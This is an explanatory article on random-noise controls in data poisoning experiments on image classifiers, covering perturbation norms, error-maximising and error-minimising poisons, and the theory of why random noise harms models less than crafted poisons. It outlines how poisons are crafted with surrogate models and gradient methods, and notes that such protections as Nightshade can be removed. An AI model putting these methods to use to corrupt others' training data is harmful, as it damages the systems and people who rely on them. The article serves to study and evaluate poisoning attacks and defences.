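# Random noise as a control in data poisoning experiments

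## Data poisoning and perturbation size

Data poisoning means altering training data to damage models trained on it. Researchers measure the damage by training a model on the altered data, testing it, and comparing its score with that of a model trained on different data. The second model's training data is often the original data with random noise added in the same amount as the poison. This comparison, called the noise control, depends on how models train and how researchers measure changes to images.

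Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, models that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its loss. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get further from the correct labels. A model can do well on its training images and badly on others, so researchers hold back a separate test set. Clean test accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18, a widely used image network of modest size, on unaltered CIFAR-10 and measured a clean test accuracy of 94.6%, compared with the 10% expected from random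 guessing.

### Availability poisons, targeted attacks and backdoors

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies poisoning attacks by their effect on the trained model. An availability poison degrades the model on all inputs. A targeted attack changes its answer on a small number of chosen inputs, and a backdoor makes it misclassify any input that contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Clean test accuracy is the natural measure of an availability poison, and lower accuracy means a stronger poison. It is almost no help in detecting a backdoor, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally on clean test images.

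Many papers call availability poisons "unlearnable examples" when the poison covers a whole dataset. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists availability attacks, perturbative availability poisons, generalization attacks and delusive attacks as other terms for unlearnable examples. Early attacks on simple models often altered only a small part of the data, but *When Priors Backfire* (2026) describes perturbing the entire training set as the standard setting for unlearnable examples.

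Here, the poisoner is whoever alters the data, and the victim is whoever trains a model on it. The poisoner changes only the images, so a poisoned picture of a ship still has the label "ship".

### Who poisons data, and why the change has to be small

Some people poison data to attack a system. NIST describes an early case in which researchers sent a spam filter training messages full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Attackers can also target the detectors that protect industrial control systems, because operators often retrain these detectors on data collected while the plant is running.

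Much of the work on images uses poisoning to protect data from unauthorised training. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted people to be able to post selfies that would be useless to anyone who scraped them to train a model. In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, also from 2021, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues wanted companies such as social media platforms to be able to display users' pictures publicly and remain the only ones who could train a good model on them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, therefore reverse the usual terms, calling the poison the defence and any method for restoring the data's usefulness the attack, though they concede that the same technique could be used for anti-competitive or malicious purposes.

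Artists use Glaze and Nightshade to protect their work from image generators by adding faint distortions to it. The University of Cambridge reported in June 2025 that people had downloaded the two programs almost nine million times. Glaze obscures the features of an artist's style, while Nightshade leads a model to associate the style with unrelated concepts. Scientific American described one artist who runs each new piece through both before posting it, although cloaking a single image can take hours. The protection may not last, because researchers at Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio built a program, LightShed, that detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and removed the distortions.

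People who poison their own selfies still want to use them as profile pictures, so they can't cover them in visible static. Attackers also avoid obvious changes, which could lead someone to delete the data. Both therefore limit how much they change each image.

### Measuring the change

A digital image is a list of numbers. In a greyscale picture each pixel has one value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and in a colour picture each pixel has three. Write the list as x. The poisoner adds a second list of the same length, the perturbation δ, and publishes

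> x′ = x + δ

The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change that the poisoner may make. A value of ε is meaningful only for a specified norm, which reduces the list of changes to a single number. The two norms common in this literature are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Saying that two perturbations are "the same size" is incomplete without specifying a norm. For example, suppose an image has three grey pixels with values 100, 150 and 200. One poisoner adds δ = (+8, −8, +8), giving 108, 142 and 208. The largest single change is 8, so the ℓ∞ norm is 8, and the ℓ2 norm is √(64 + 64 + 64), or about 13.9. Another poisoner adds 12 to only the middle pixel, δ = (0, +12, 0), so both norms are 12. An ℓ∞ limit of 8 allows only the first perturbation, while an ℓ2 limit of 12 allows only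 the second.

Papers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 steps out of 255 is written as 8/255, about 3% of the full range. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately and means the same thing for an image of any dimensions, but an ℓ2 limit has to grow with the number of pixels to stay equally strict. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) uses an ℓ2 limit of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on STL-10, whose images have nine times as many pixels. The same change per pixel has three times the ℓ2 norm on an STL-10 image, so the two limits are equally strict.

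### Why 8/255

The usual limit for small images is an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, which poisoning researchers took from work on adversarial examples. These are images altered slightly so that an already trained model misclassifies them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used an ℓ∞ limit of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale, for their CIFAR-10 experiments. They considered the ℓ∞ limit a natural candidate for capturing visual similarity and left better measures to future research.

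The limit of 8/255 then became standard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted it in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for models that resist adversarial examples. Under the ℓ∞ norm, they set limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs in ImageNet. Under the ℓ2 norm, they set a limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They reasoned that no change within these limits should alter an image's true label. This is a weaker condition than invisibility, since people can often see that a picture is grainy and still recognize the ship in it. When Huang and colleagues brought the limit into work on unlearnable examples, they cited earlier adversarial research for the stronger claim that people cannot perceive changes of this size. A few months later, Fowl and colleagues simply called the limit standard practice.

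It is unclear how noticeable perturbations of 8/255 are. The detection survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used photographs of birds, and participants were first shown an image at 8/255 as an example of a *highly* perturbed picture. But in the user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants told to look for perturbations flagged only 27.4% of the altered images at a limit of 8, compared with 42% at 16. They also misjudged more of the clean images at the lower limit. The two studies used different pictures and perturbation methods, so their results do not directly contradict each other. There is more agreement that larger limits produce visible changes. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows a perturbation at 16/255 that erases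 the kerb beside a bobsled and adds faint shapes to the white background.

A perturbation size of 8/255 is a convention with a plausible visual rationale. Because it is widely used, readers can compare results from different papers. It is also a compromise between visibility and damage. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports that, in tests from 2/255 to 32/255, smaller perturbations are harder to see but do less damage.

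### The poisoner's problem

Within the limit, the poisoner looks for the perturbations that will leave the victim's model as bad as possible on clean data. The difficulty is that the poisoner never touches that model. The victim trains it later, on the poisoned images, and does so as well as possible. The poisoner has to choose δ while anticipating the victim's response, which gives a problem with two levels:

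> maximise over δ: E[ L( f(x; θ(δ)), y ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every i
>
> where θ(δ) = the θ that minimises Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here f is the model, θ its parameters and L the loss. The lower line is the victim's training run, which finds the parameters with the lowest total loss on the training images xᵢ with their perturbations δᵢ and labels yᵢ. These parameters depend on the perturbations, so they are written θ(δ). The upper line is the poisoner's aim, which is to make the average loss high on clean images x, with labels y, that the model has not seen. E denotes this average.

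For some simple models, the poisoner can solve the lower-level problem exactly and use the solution to choose δ. Even then the computation can be heavy, and *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) proposes a method for linear classifiers that requires less of it. The exact approach is infeasible for neural networks, because each step of improving δ requires working out how a small change in δ would affect the finished model. To do that, the poisoner would have to run the whole of training and then differentiate back through every training update.

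Poisoners therefore train their own network, called a surrogate model, and use it to compute the perturbations. They hope the perturbations will also harm the victim's model, which may have a different design. This often works. Fowl and colleagues computed perturbations on a ResNet-18, and five different architectures trained on the resulting data all ended with between 6% and 11% clean test accuracy.

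### Raising the loss or lowering it

The two main ways of using a surrogate work in opposite directions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for keeping models from memorising data, still uses them to categorise part of the field.

Error-maximising perturbations raise the surrogate's loss on the training images. Fowl and colleagues trained a surrogate on clean data, froze it, and altered each image with 250 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then reduces any total change larger than ε back to ε. A perturbed image of a ship now contains features that a network associates with another class, such as frogs, but its label is still "ship", so a model trained on it learns to associate those features with ships. The researchers tested this explanation by giving the poisoned images the labels that the surrogate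 assigned to them. Models trained on the relabelled images did almost as well as models trained on clean ones. With the original labels, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 6.25%, below random guessing.

Huang and colleagues introduced error-minimising perturbations, which lower the loss instead. The poisoner alternates between training the surrogate for a few steps on the perturbed images and adjusting the perturbations to lower its loss further, and stops once the surrogate's error rate is close to zero. A victim's model then reaches a low loss early, so little in its training pushes it to learn what a ship looks like. It learns a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is missing from clean test images. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on such data scored 19.9%.

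Both methods optimise the surrogate's loss on perturbed training images, but the poisoner wants the victim to have a high loss on clean test images. Achieving the first doesn't guarantee the second, so the only way to tell whether a poison works is to train a victim on it. Huang and colleagues had tried error-maximising perturbations, with 20 steps of PGD and a separate perturbation for each image, and found that the network still learned from the data.

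A perturbation can be crafted without a surrogate model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues started with a few rows and columns of random numbers and used a fixed rule to compute each remaining value from its neighbours. This method requires no optimisation, whereas they estimate that crafting the main CIFAR-10 poison of Fowl and colleagues takes roughly six hours on four graphics processors.

### One perturbation per image, or one per class

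The poisoner also decides how many different perturbations to make. Sample-wise perturbations are made separately for each training image, so xᵢ becomes xᵢ + δᵢ, and CIFAR-10 requires 50,000 of them. Class-wise perturbations are the same for every image with a given label, so xᵢ becomes xᵢ + δ_yᵢ, and CIFAR-10 requires ten, such as one for all the ships and another for all the frogs.

A class-wise perturbation adds the same pattern to every image in a class, so a model can learn to predict the label from the pattern and ignore the picture. The error-minimising method of Huang and colleagues was somewhat stronger in this form, reducing test accuracy to 16.4%, compared with 19.9% when each image had its own perturbation. The repetition is also a weakness, because anyone can recover the pattern by averaging the images of a class, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out.

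Sample-wise perturbations can also be designed to encode the label. The rule-based poison gives every image its own perturbation but uses a different rule for each class, so the perturbations for all ship images, for example, share a hidden pattern. Random noise drawn separately for each image can change the pixels by just as much but has no such pattern.

When a model trained on poisoned images scores poorly on clean test images, the altered data made it worse, but the poisoner's design may not be responsible. Any change of that size might have caused some of the drop in performance. Training another model on the original images, with random noise added within the same limit, measures that effect.

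## What a comparison with clean data alone leaves out

The gap in performance between a poisoned model and a clean one combines the harm that any corruption the size of the poison would cause with the harm specific to the poison's design. Repeating the experiment measures the gap more precisely but does not separate the two effects. To separate them, the researcher needs a third model, trained on data with equally large random noise and with the same labels and procedure as the other two.

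### Noise drop and excess drop

Let A_clean, A_noise and A_poison be the clean test accuracies of the three models. Then

> noise drop = A_clean − A_noise
>
> excess drop = A_noise − A_poison
>
> total drop = A_clean − A_poison = noise drop + excess drop

The noise drop is the accuracy lost by adding random noise. The excess drop is the further accuracy lost when the crafted poison replaces that noise. An excess drop close to zero means the poison did about as much damage as noise of the same size, and a negative one means it did less.

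The two drops always add up to the total because A_noise cancels out, as any number in its place would. This does not mean that the harm from corruption and the harm from the poison's design add up inside the model. A model trained on the poison is not trained on the random noise. If it learns a shortcut and ignores the rest of the image, graininess that would have hurt another model may not lower its accuracy.

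In March 2021 Fowl and colleagues reported a case in which the harm from random noise did not add to the harm from the poison. As a possible defence, they trained a model on poisoned images and added random noise of the same magnitude as the poison during training. Accuracy rose from 44.82% to 48.36%, presumably because the noise disrupted the crafted pattern.

A larger excess drop is not always better for the poisoner. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* divides earlier work into papers that aim for accuracy close to random guessing and papers that aim for the lowest accuracy possible. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right 10% of the time, a poison that lowers accuracy to 6% has an excess drop 4 points larger than one that lowers it to 10%. But a model with 6% accuracy has learned something about the classes, since it is right less often than random guessing. A data owner who wants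 the images to teach a model nothing should prefer the poison that lowers accuracy to 10%.

### A worked example

In their March 2021 paper *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, Fowl and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on clean CIFAR-10 and on three versions with perturbations limited to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

Their own poison uses gradient alignment. They trained a network on clean data and calculated which change to its parameters would make it mislabel images. They then adjusted the perturbations until ordinary training on the perturbed images would push the parameters in nearly the same direction. Such training lowers a victim network's loss on the poisoned images while making it worse at classifying clean ones.

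The second poison was TensorClog, which Shen, Zhu and Ma published in 2019. It stalls training by shrinking the gradients, the signals used to update a network's parameters. They designed it for a victim who reuses a known, frozen network and trains only the layers after it. Fowl and colleagues rebuilt the method inside their own crafting procedure to test it on networks trained from scratch, so its score here may not reflect how well it works in its intended setting.

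The last version had random noise, drawn once and kept fixed. They included it to "tease apart the effect of crafted versus non-crafted perturbations". They moved every pixel value by the maximum of 8/255 (corner noise), because their crafted perturbations also changed most pixels by that much. The accuracies below are theirs, and the drops are the differences between them.

| Training data | Clean test accuracy (%) | Total drop | Noise drop | Excess drop |
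|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.16 ± 0.08 | | | |
| Random noise | 90.52 ± 0.08 | 2.64 | 2.64 | |
| TensorClog | 84.24 ± 0.17 | 8.92 | 2.64 | 6.28 |
| Gradient alignment | 36.83 ± 1.94 | 56.33 | 2.64 | 53.69 |

The noise drop equals about 30% of TensorClog's total drop and less than 5% of gradient alignment's, so the control matters much more for the weaker poison. Without it, a reader would know that TensorClog lowered the model's score by 8.92 points but not whether random noise would have done the same. The two poisons rank the same with or without the control, because both excess drops are measured from the same noise score. Researchers who only want to know which of two poisons is stronger don't need the control, provided that both poisons have the same size.

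The ± figures are standard errors, which estimate how much an average would vary if someone repeated the experiment. For the difference between two independent averages, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the squares. For TensorClog's excess drop this gives

> √(0.17² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.19

The excess drop of 6.28 is about 33 times its standard error. Statisticians often treat a difference of two standard errors as unlikely to be chance, so TensorClog's design almost certainly caused some of the damage. The noise drop of 2.64 is also real, since it is about 23 times its standard error of about 0.11.

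These calculations cover repeats of one set-up, but a poison's score can vary a good deal between set-ups. Elsewhere in the same paper, a ResNet-18 trained on a gradient alignment poison at 8/255 scored 44.82%, and another, trained with code from a public repository, scored 55.34%. Both scores are well outside the range expected from a standard error of 1.94. A 6-point difference between scores from two papers would therefore deserve far less confidence than TensorClog's excess drop.

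Fowl and colleagues did not repeat the noise control on their other datasets. On ImageNet, their poison reduced accuracy from 65.70% to 37.58% at 8/255, and noise would have to be far more harmful there than on CIFAR-10 to explain much of that drop. The results on faces are harder to interpret. Fowl and colleagues trained a network on poisoned photographs of celebrities and tested how accurately it classified pairs of pictures from another collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, as showing the same person or different people. Accuracy fell from 97.93% to 95.20%, a loss of 2.73 points. Noise caused almost the same drop on CIFAR-10, but that figure was measured on ten classes of small images and doesn't apply to face recognition, so the face result alone can't show whether the poison did more harm than random noise would have.

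In the same experiment, accuracy fell a further 8.45 points, to 86.75%, when the researchers crafted the perturbations with a larger surrogate, a ResNet-50. The size limit, the photographs and the victim's architecture were the same, so the further loss most likely came from better crafting. Comparing two crafted poisons can therefore show that design matters, but it doesn't measure how much damage noise would do.

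### Testing an explanation

Researchers can also use the noise control to test explanations of why a poison works. Most possible arrays of pixel values look like static. Photographs occupy only a tiny region of the space of possible arrays, called the natural image manifold. A common view in 2021 was that adversarial examples lie outside this region. If so, a model trained only on adversarial examples would be unprepared for ordinary photographs, and this mismatch could explain the damage.

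In June 2021, Fowl and colleagues used random noise to argue against this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. Noise also takes images out of the region, since photographs don't normally contain independent static at every pixel. If leaving the region were enough to ruin a model, training on noisy images should ruin it too. But the model trained on noise scored 90.52%, the same as in the March paper, compared with 94.56% for the clean model and 6.25% for the model trained on their new poison. The noise drop was 4.04 points and the excess drop was 84.27 points.

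The argument counts against the claim that any departure of this size does the damage, but not against a narrower one. Crafted perturbations might take images out of the region in directions that strongly affect a network, while noise with the same ℓ∞ norm spreads its changes over directions that mostly have little effect on it. The noise control can't distinguish this possibility from the researchers' explanation, which is that the perturbations contain features of the wrong class.

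Fowl and colleagues therefore examined what the victim models had learned. A ResNet-18 labelled 99.99% of its poisoned training images correctly but only 6.16% of the clean originals, so it had fit the poisoned images without learning anything useful about the clean ones. The researchers then perturbed all the images of each class towards one other class, for example dogs towards cats. The victim trained on these images labelled clean cats as dogs. If the poisoned images had simply been unlike clean ones, its mistakes would not be expected to follow this pattern.

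In their relabelling experiment, the researchers gave each poisoned image the label that the surrogate assigned to it. A ResNet-18 trained on the relabelled images scored 78.98%. The surrogate's labels might have been informative enough to produce this result with any pictures, so as a control the researchers also had the surrogate label photographs of house numbers. A ResNet-18 trained on those scored only 30.19% on CIFAR-10. The poisoned images must therefore have contained useful features of the classes that the surrogate assigned to them.

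One experiment used perturbations crafted against a surrogate that had been through adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small perturbations. A ResNet-18 trained on this poison reached 81.79% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for poison crafted against an ordinary surrogate under the same limit of 8/255. Optimising a perturbation and using the full size limit are evidently not enough to cause severe damage.

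*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports a more recent result that supports this. Its method perturbs images to hide the features that a simple linear classifier would use and to add a pattern from which such a classifier can read the label. A ResNet-18 trained on images perturbed only to hide those features scored 90.71%, close to the 91.45% reported for clean data. When the method also added the label pattern and gave it most of the weight, the score was 15.98%. The version without the label pattern partly serves as a noise control, because it shows that perturbations within 8/255 can be almost harmless in that set-up. It is an imperfect substitute because its perturbations are not random and may not have the same average size as the poison's.

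### Label flips as a baseline

Researchers sometimes use a random baseline that changes something other than the pixels. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) introduced a method now known as DeepConfuse. It trains one network to generate perturbations and a second to serve as the victim, and adjusts the generator to make the victim as inaccurate as possible on clean images. The paper compares training on the poisoned data with training on clean data for three datasets, and varies ε on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It reports no model trained on random pixel noise.

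In an experiment that poisoned only part of the data, Feng and colleagues compared their poison with random label flips. This comparison shows whether a poisoned image does as much harm as a mislabeled one, but not whether the perturbation's design matters, because a label flip doesn't change the image and so has no perturbation size ε to match.

How much the missing noise control matters depends on the dataset:

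- On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25%. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, and noise that says nothing about the label gives a model no means of avoiding the right answer almost every time. The design must have contributed, even though the limit was very loose, at 0.3 of the full pixel range.
- On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 77.28% to 28.77% with a limit of 0.032, or roughly 8/255. Fowl and colleagues later supplied the missing comparison. In their June 2021 tests on a ResNet-18, DeepConfuse left 31.10% and random noise left 90.52%, an excess drop of 59.42 points.
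- The remaining task was to tell bulbuls, a kind of songbird, from jellyfish in ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The limit was 0.1, about three times 8/255, and the poisoned result had a standard deviation of 11.19 points over ten repeats. Noise of that size might have caused a substantial part of the drop.

Feng and colleagues had other evidence that their perturbations carried information. They tested the trained classifiers on perturbations generated from test images, without the images themselves. The classifiers gave the correct label 95.15% of the time on MNIST, 93.00% on the ImageNet pair and 72.98% on CIFAR-10. With noise drawn separately for each image, they would have done no better than chance. The test supports the view that the models had learned to classify by the perturbations, but it doesn't estimate how much random noise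 alone would have lowered accuracy.

### Noise controls in recent papers

The noise control has not become routine. Six papers from 2025 and 2026 show what researchers now compare their poisons with. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) tests existing poisons with new measures of how much a model learns from them. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) crafts perturbations that make the classes overlap, which raises the lowest error any classifier could achieve. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) also proposes a new poison and compares it with earlier ones. The other three are *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, *When Priors Backfire* and *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization*.

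Several data poisoning experiments use a clean-only control, a model trained on only the unpoisoned part of a partly poisoned dataset. Comparing against this control shows whether the poisoned images help or harm a victim who also has clean ones, but not whether images with random noise would have had the same effect.

| Paper | Comparisons | Noise drawn separately for each image |
|---|---|---|
| *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* | Six existing poisons | Not among the methods in its benchmark |
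| Zhang and colleagues | Clean training, two earlier poisons, clean-only control | None in the main text |
| *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* | Clean training, eight earlier poisons, clean-only control | None |
| *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* | Eight earlier poisons | Not among its baseline methods |
| *When Priors Backfire* | Clean training, six earlier poisons, clean-only control | None |
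| *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* | Clean-only control, in its tests on partly poisoned data | None in those tests |

A paper that doesn't list random noise among its baseline methods may still test it elsewhere, and six papers are too few to estimate how common the control is. Some of these comparisons do include random numbers, but as a poison. For example, one of the earlier methods in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* builds its perturbations from random patterns that differ from class to class and so reveal the label.

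Leaving out a random noise control probably changes little for the strongest results. Zhang and colleagues' poison reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.12% to 28.12%, a drop of 67 points. A drop from noise similar to the 2.64 points in the March 2021 experiment would be about 4% of that.

Small drops in accuracy are a different case, and recent papers report many of them. *When Priors Backfire* tests poisons on pretrained models, which have already been trained on a large dataset before they are trained on the poisoned one. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached 84.10% accuracy after training on clean CIFAR-10 and 82.72% after training on a poison called Transferable Unlearnable Examples. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy was 55.73% with clean data and 55.53% with the error-minimising poison. The paper concludes that pretrained models can bypass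 the shortcuts in existing poisons, and these scores support that.

A comparison with clean data alone doesn't show whether the poisons retain any effect of their own. The loss of 1.38 points on CIFAR-10 could come entirely from corruption, or partly from what remains of the shortcut. The poison might even have done less damage than noise, which would make its excess drop negative. We can't use the 2.64 points from 2021 to decide, because that model was trained from scratch and a pretrained one may be more or less sensitive to noise. It is also unclear whether the 1.38-point loss is more than chance, because the paper averages scores over five runs but gives no standard errors.

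*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* has a similar case in its tests of CUDA, an earlier poison that applies a different randomly generated filter to each class of images. In its original form, CUDA changes pixel values by almost 22/255 on average, and a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached only 24.74% accuracy. For a fair comparison, the researchers also clipped CUDA's changes to 8/255, and the model then scored 87.45%, 4 points below clean training. They describe the clipped version's protection as noticeably weaker. Whether it protects the images any better than random noise is an open question, since 4 points is close to the drops caused by random noise in the two 2021 papers. The researchers could easily have tested this, because their own method starts from uniform random noise between −8/255 and +8/255, and they could have trained a model on images with only that noise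 added.

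## Why independent noise of the same size does little damage

In the March 2021 experiment, corner noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by only 2.64 points, while gradient alignment lowered it by 56.33. The two perturbations are the same size but point in different directions. A model's output depends on thousands of pixel values, so the effects of independent random changes mostly cancel out, while a poisoner can choose changes whose effects add up.

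### A linear model

A linear classifier shows the cancellation most clearly. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results to get a score:

> score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here d is the number of pixel values. Suppose a positive score means "ship" and a negative score means "truck". Adding a perturbation δ to the image changes the score by w·δ, whatever the picture shows.

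With corner noise, each pixel value moves by +ε or −ε with equal probability, so the average change in the score is zero. The signs are independent, so the variances of the separate contributions add up, and the square root of their sum gives the typical change. A poisoner who knows the weights can do much better by matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, so that every contribution pushes the score the same way:

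> random corner noise: typical change = ε √(w₁² + … + w_d²) = ε‖w‖₂
>
> aligned perturbation: change = ε (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

The ℓ1 norm, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit can change the score by at most ε‖w‖₁.

If all the weights have the same magnitude, the aligned change is √d times the typical random one. A 32×32 colour image has d = 3,072 pixel values, so the ratio is about 55. Similarly, the numbers of heads and tails in 3,072 coin tosses typically differ by about 55, but would differ by 3,072 if every toss came up heads.

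For example, let every weight be +0.01 or −0.01, and let ε be 8/255. Corner noise typically changes the score by 0.017, and the aligned perturbation changes it by 0.96. The aligned perturbation is therefore enough to make the classifier label a ship with a score of 0.5 as a truck. Random noise would need to change the score by 29 times its typical amount to do the same, which in practice never happens.

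The ratio is smaller when a few pixels carry most of the weight. If the classifier uses only one pixel, noise and the aligned perturbation change the score by the same amount. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) showed that for weights in a random direction, the ratio of the two norms approaches about 0.8√d as d grows, which is about 44 for a CIFAR-10 image.

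Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the same reasoning to explain why classifiers are easy to fool. The ℓ∞ limit doesn't depend on the number of pixels in an image, but the effect of an aligned perturbation grows with that number. In their test on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, aligned perturbations at a quarter of the full pixel range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

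### Curved decision boundaries

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of images on which it is undecided between two classes. The boundary is flat for a linear classifier but can curve for a neural network, which is nonlinear. If it curved sharply around each image, random noise might push the image across it almost as easily as a crafted perturbation would.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much a decision boundary can curve before the √d advantage is lost. They compared the ℓ2 length of the shortest perturbation that changes an image's label with the ℓ2 distance the image has to move in a random direction before its label changes. For linear classifiers, they proved that the random distance is √d times the shortest one, up to constants that depend on how certain the result has to be. With ten classes and 3,072 pixel values,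 their bound means that in at least 89% of random directions, the image has to move at least about 14 times the shortest distance. The guaranteed factor is well below √3,072, or about 55, because some random directions point partly towards the boundary.

They then proved a similar result for curved boundaries, with slightly wider constants, under two conditions:

- The boundary between each pair of classes must be smooth. The corners where three or more classes meet don't count against this, and neither do boundaries with classes that are far from the image.
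- The boundary must be nearly flat compared with the image's distance from it. Fawzi and colleagues measured flatness by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. For a single random direction and 3,072 pixel values, the ball's radius has to be more than 15,000 times the image's distance from the boundary, and higher certainty requires a larger ball still.

The second condition is very strict and hard to check for a real network. Fawzi and colleagues considered the curvature too difficult to estimate in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks. In these slices, the boundaries were close to flat except at the corners.

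They also tested the prediction in a setting that combines randomness with an attacker's choice. They drew m random directions, which an attacker may combine freely, and looked for the shortest combination that changed the label. In theory, its length is √(d/m) times that of the shortest perturbation overall. On four networks, with m between d/100 and d, the measured average was never more than 10% above the prediction. They did not report the same measurement for single random directions. Franceschi and colleagues ran a test closer to the noise control. They added noise drawn uniformly within an ℓ∞ limit to 200 ImageNet photographs, and their estimate, also proportional to √d, accurately predicted how much noise a large network could tolerate.

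In the mixed setting, if m is one hundredth of d, the attacker cannot use 99% of the dimensions but still needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum length. A small amount of optimisation therefore removes much of the protection that randomness gives. A researcher who draws many noise patterns and keeps the one that most disrupts a model's predictions no longer has a purely random control.

The factor of 55 is a guide to real networks, where measured ratios may differ. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave in significantly non-linear ways even within small perturbations of an image, and more so in the direction of a crafted perturbation than in a random direction. The linear calculation is therefore more reliable for the noise than for the poison.

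### From testing to training

All of these results concern trained classifiers tested on perturbed images. In a poisoning experiment, the model is trained on perturbed images instead. Noise that barely changes a trained model's score might still cause a new model to learn the wrong weights.

For a linear model with squared loss, the effect of noise on training has an exact formula. Let the label y be +1 for a ship and −1 for a truck, and let the loss be the squared difference between the label and the score. For a training image with noise,

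> (y − w·(x + δ))² = (y − w·x)² − 2(y − w·x)(w·δ) + (w·δ)²

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The noise has an average of zero whatever the image and label are, so the middle term averages to zero. If the noise on each pixel value is independent and has variance σ², the last term averages to σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The expected loss is therefore

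> E[(y − w·(x + δ))²] = (y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖₂²

Training on noisy images is, on average, the same as training on clean images with a penalty on large weights. Practitioners often add this penalty deliberately and call it weight decay or ridge regression. It is a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

At ε = 8/255, the penalty is small. Corner noise has σ = ε, so σ² is about 0.001. For the weights of ±0.01 in the earlier example, the penalty adds 0.0003 to the loss, compared with a loss of 1 for a model that gives every image a score of 0.

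A poison works through the middle term. If the poisoner adds the aligned perturbation to every ship and subtracts it from every truck, w·δ is 0.96 for ships and −0.96 for trucks, close to the target scores of +1 and −1. The model could reach a loss of about 0.001 from the perturbations alone, so training favors weights that are useless on clean images. Independent noise doesn't have this effect because it is uncorrelated with the label. When a whole class shares one random pattern, the noise does predict the label, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report accuracy of around 10%, compared with about 90% for noise drawn separately for each image.

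The penalty does not shrink all the weights equally. The differences between training images can be broken down into uncorrelated patterns, from broad ones such as overall brightness to fine textures. If the strength of a pattern has variance λ across the images, then with plenty of data the noise multiplies the model's weight on that pattern by

> λ / (λ + σ²)

A pattern with 100 times the variance of the noise loses 1% of its weight, one with the same variance loses half, and one with a tenth of the variance loses 91%. Noise always multiplies the weight by a positive factor, so it can weaken what the model learns about a pattern but can't reverse it. Error-maximising poisons do cause such reversals. For example, models trained on perturbed images of dogs classified clean images of cats as dogs.

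Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result from linear models to neural networks. He wrote the network's output on a noisy image as its output on the clean image plus corrections for the noise. The correction proportional to the noise averages to zero, as the middle term does above. In training, the remaining effect is a penalty equal to the noise variance times the squared gradient of the output, where the gradient measures how sharply the output changes with the pixels. For a linear model the gradient is w, so the penalty is again proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Bishop found a similar penalty for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, but that penalty weights the gradient according to the network's confidence.

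His derivation assumes small noise, a large dataset and a network flexible enough to come close to the best possible answer. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) restates the result for networks that fit their training points almost exactly and concludes that noise makes the learned function flat around each point.

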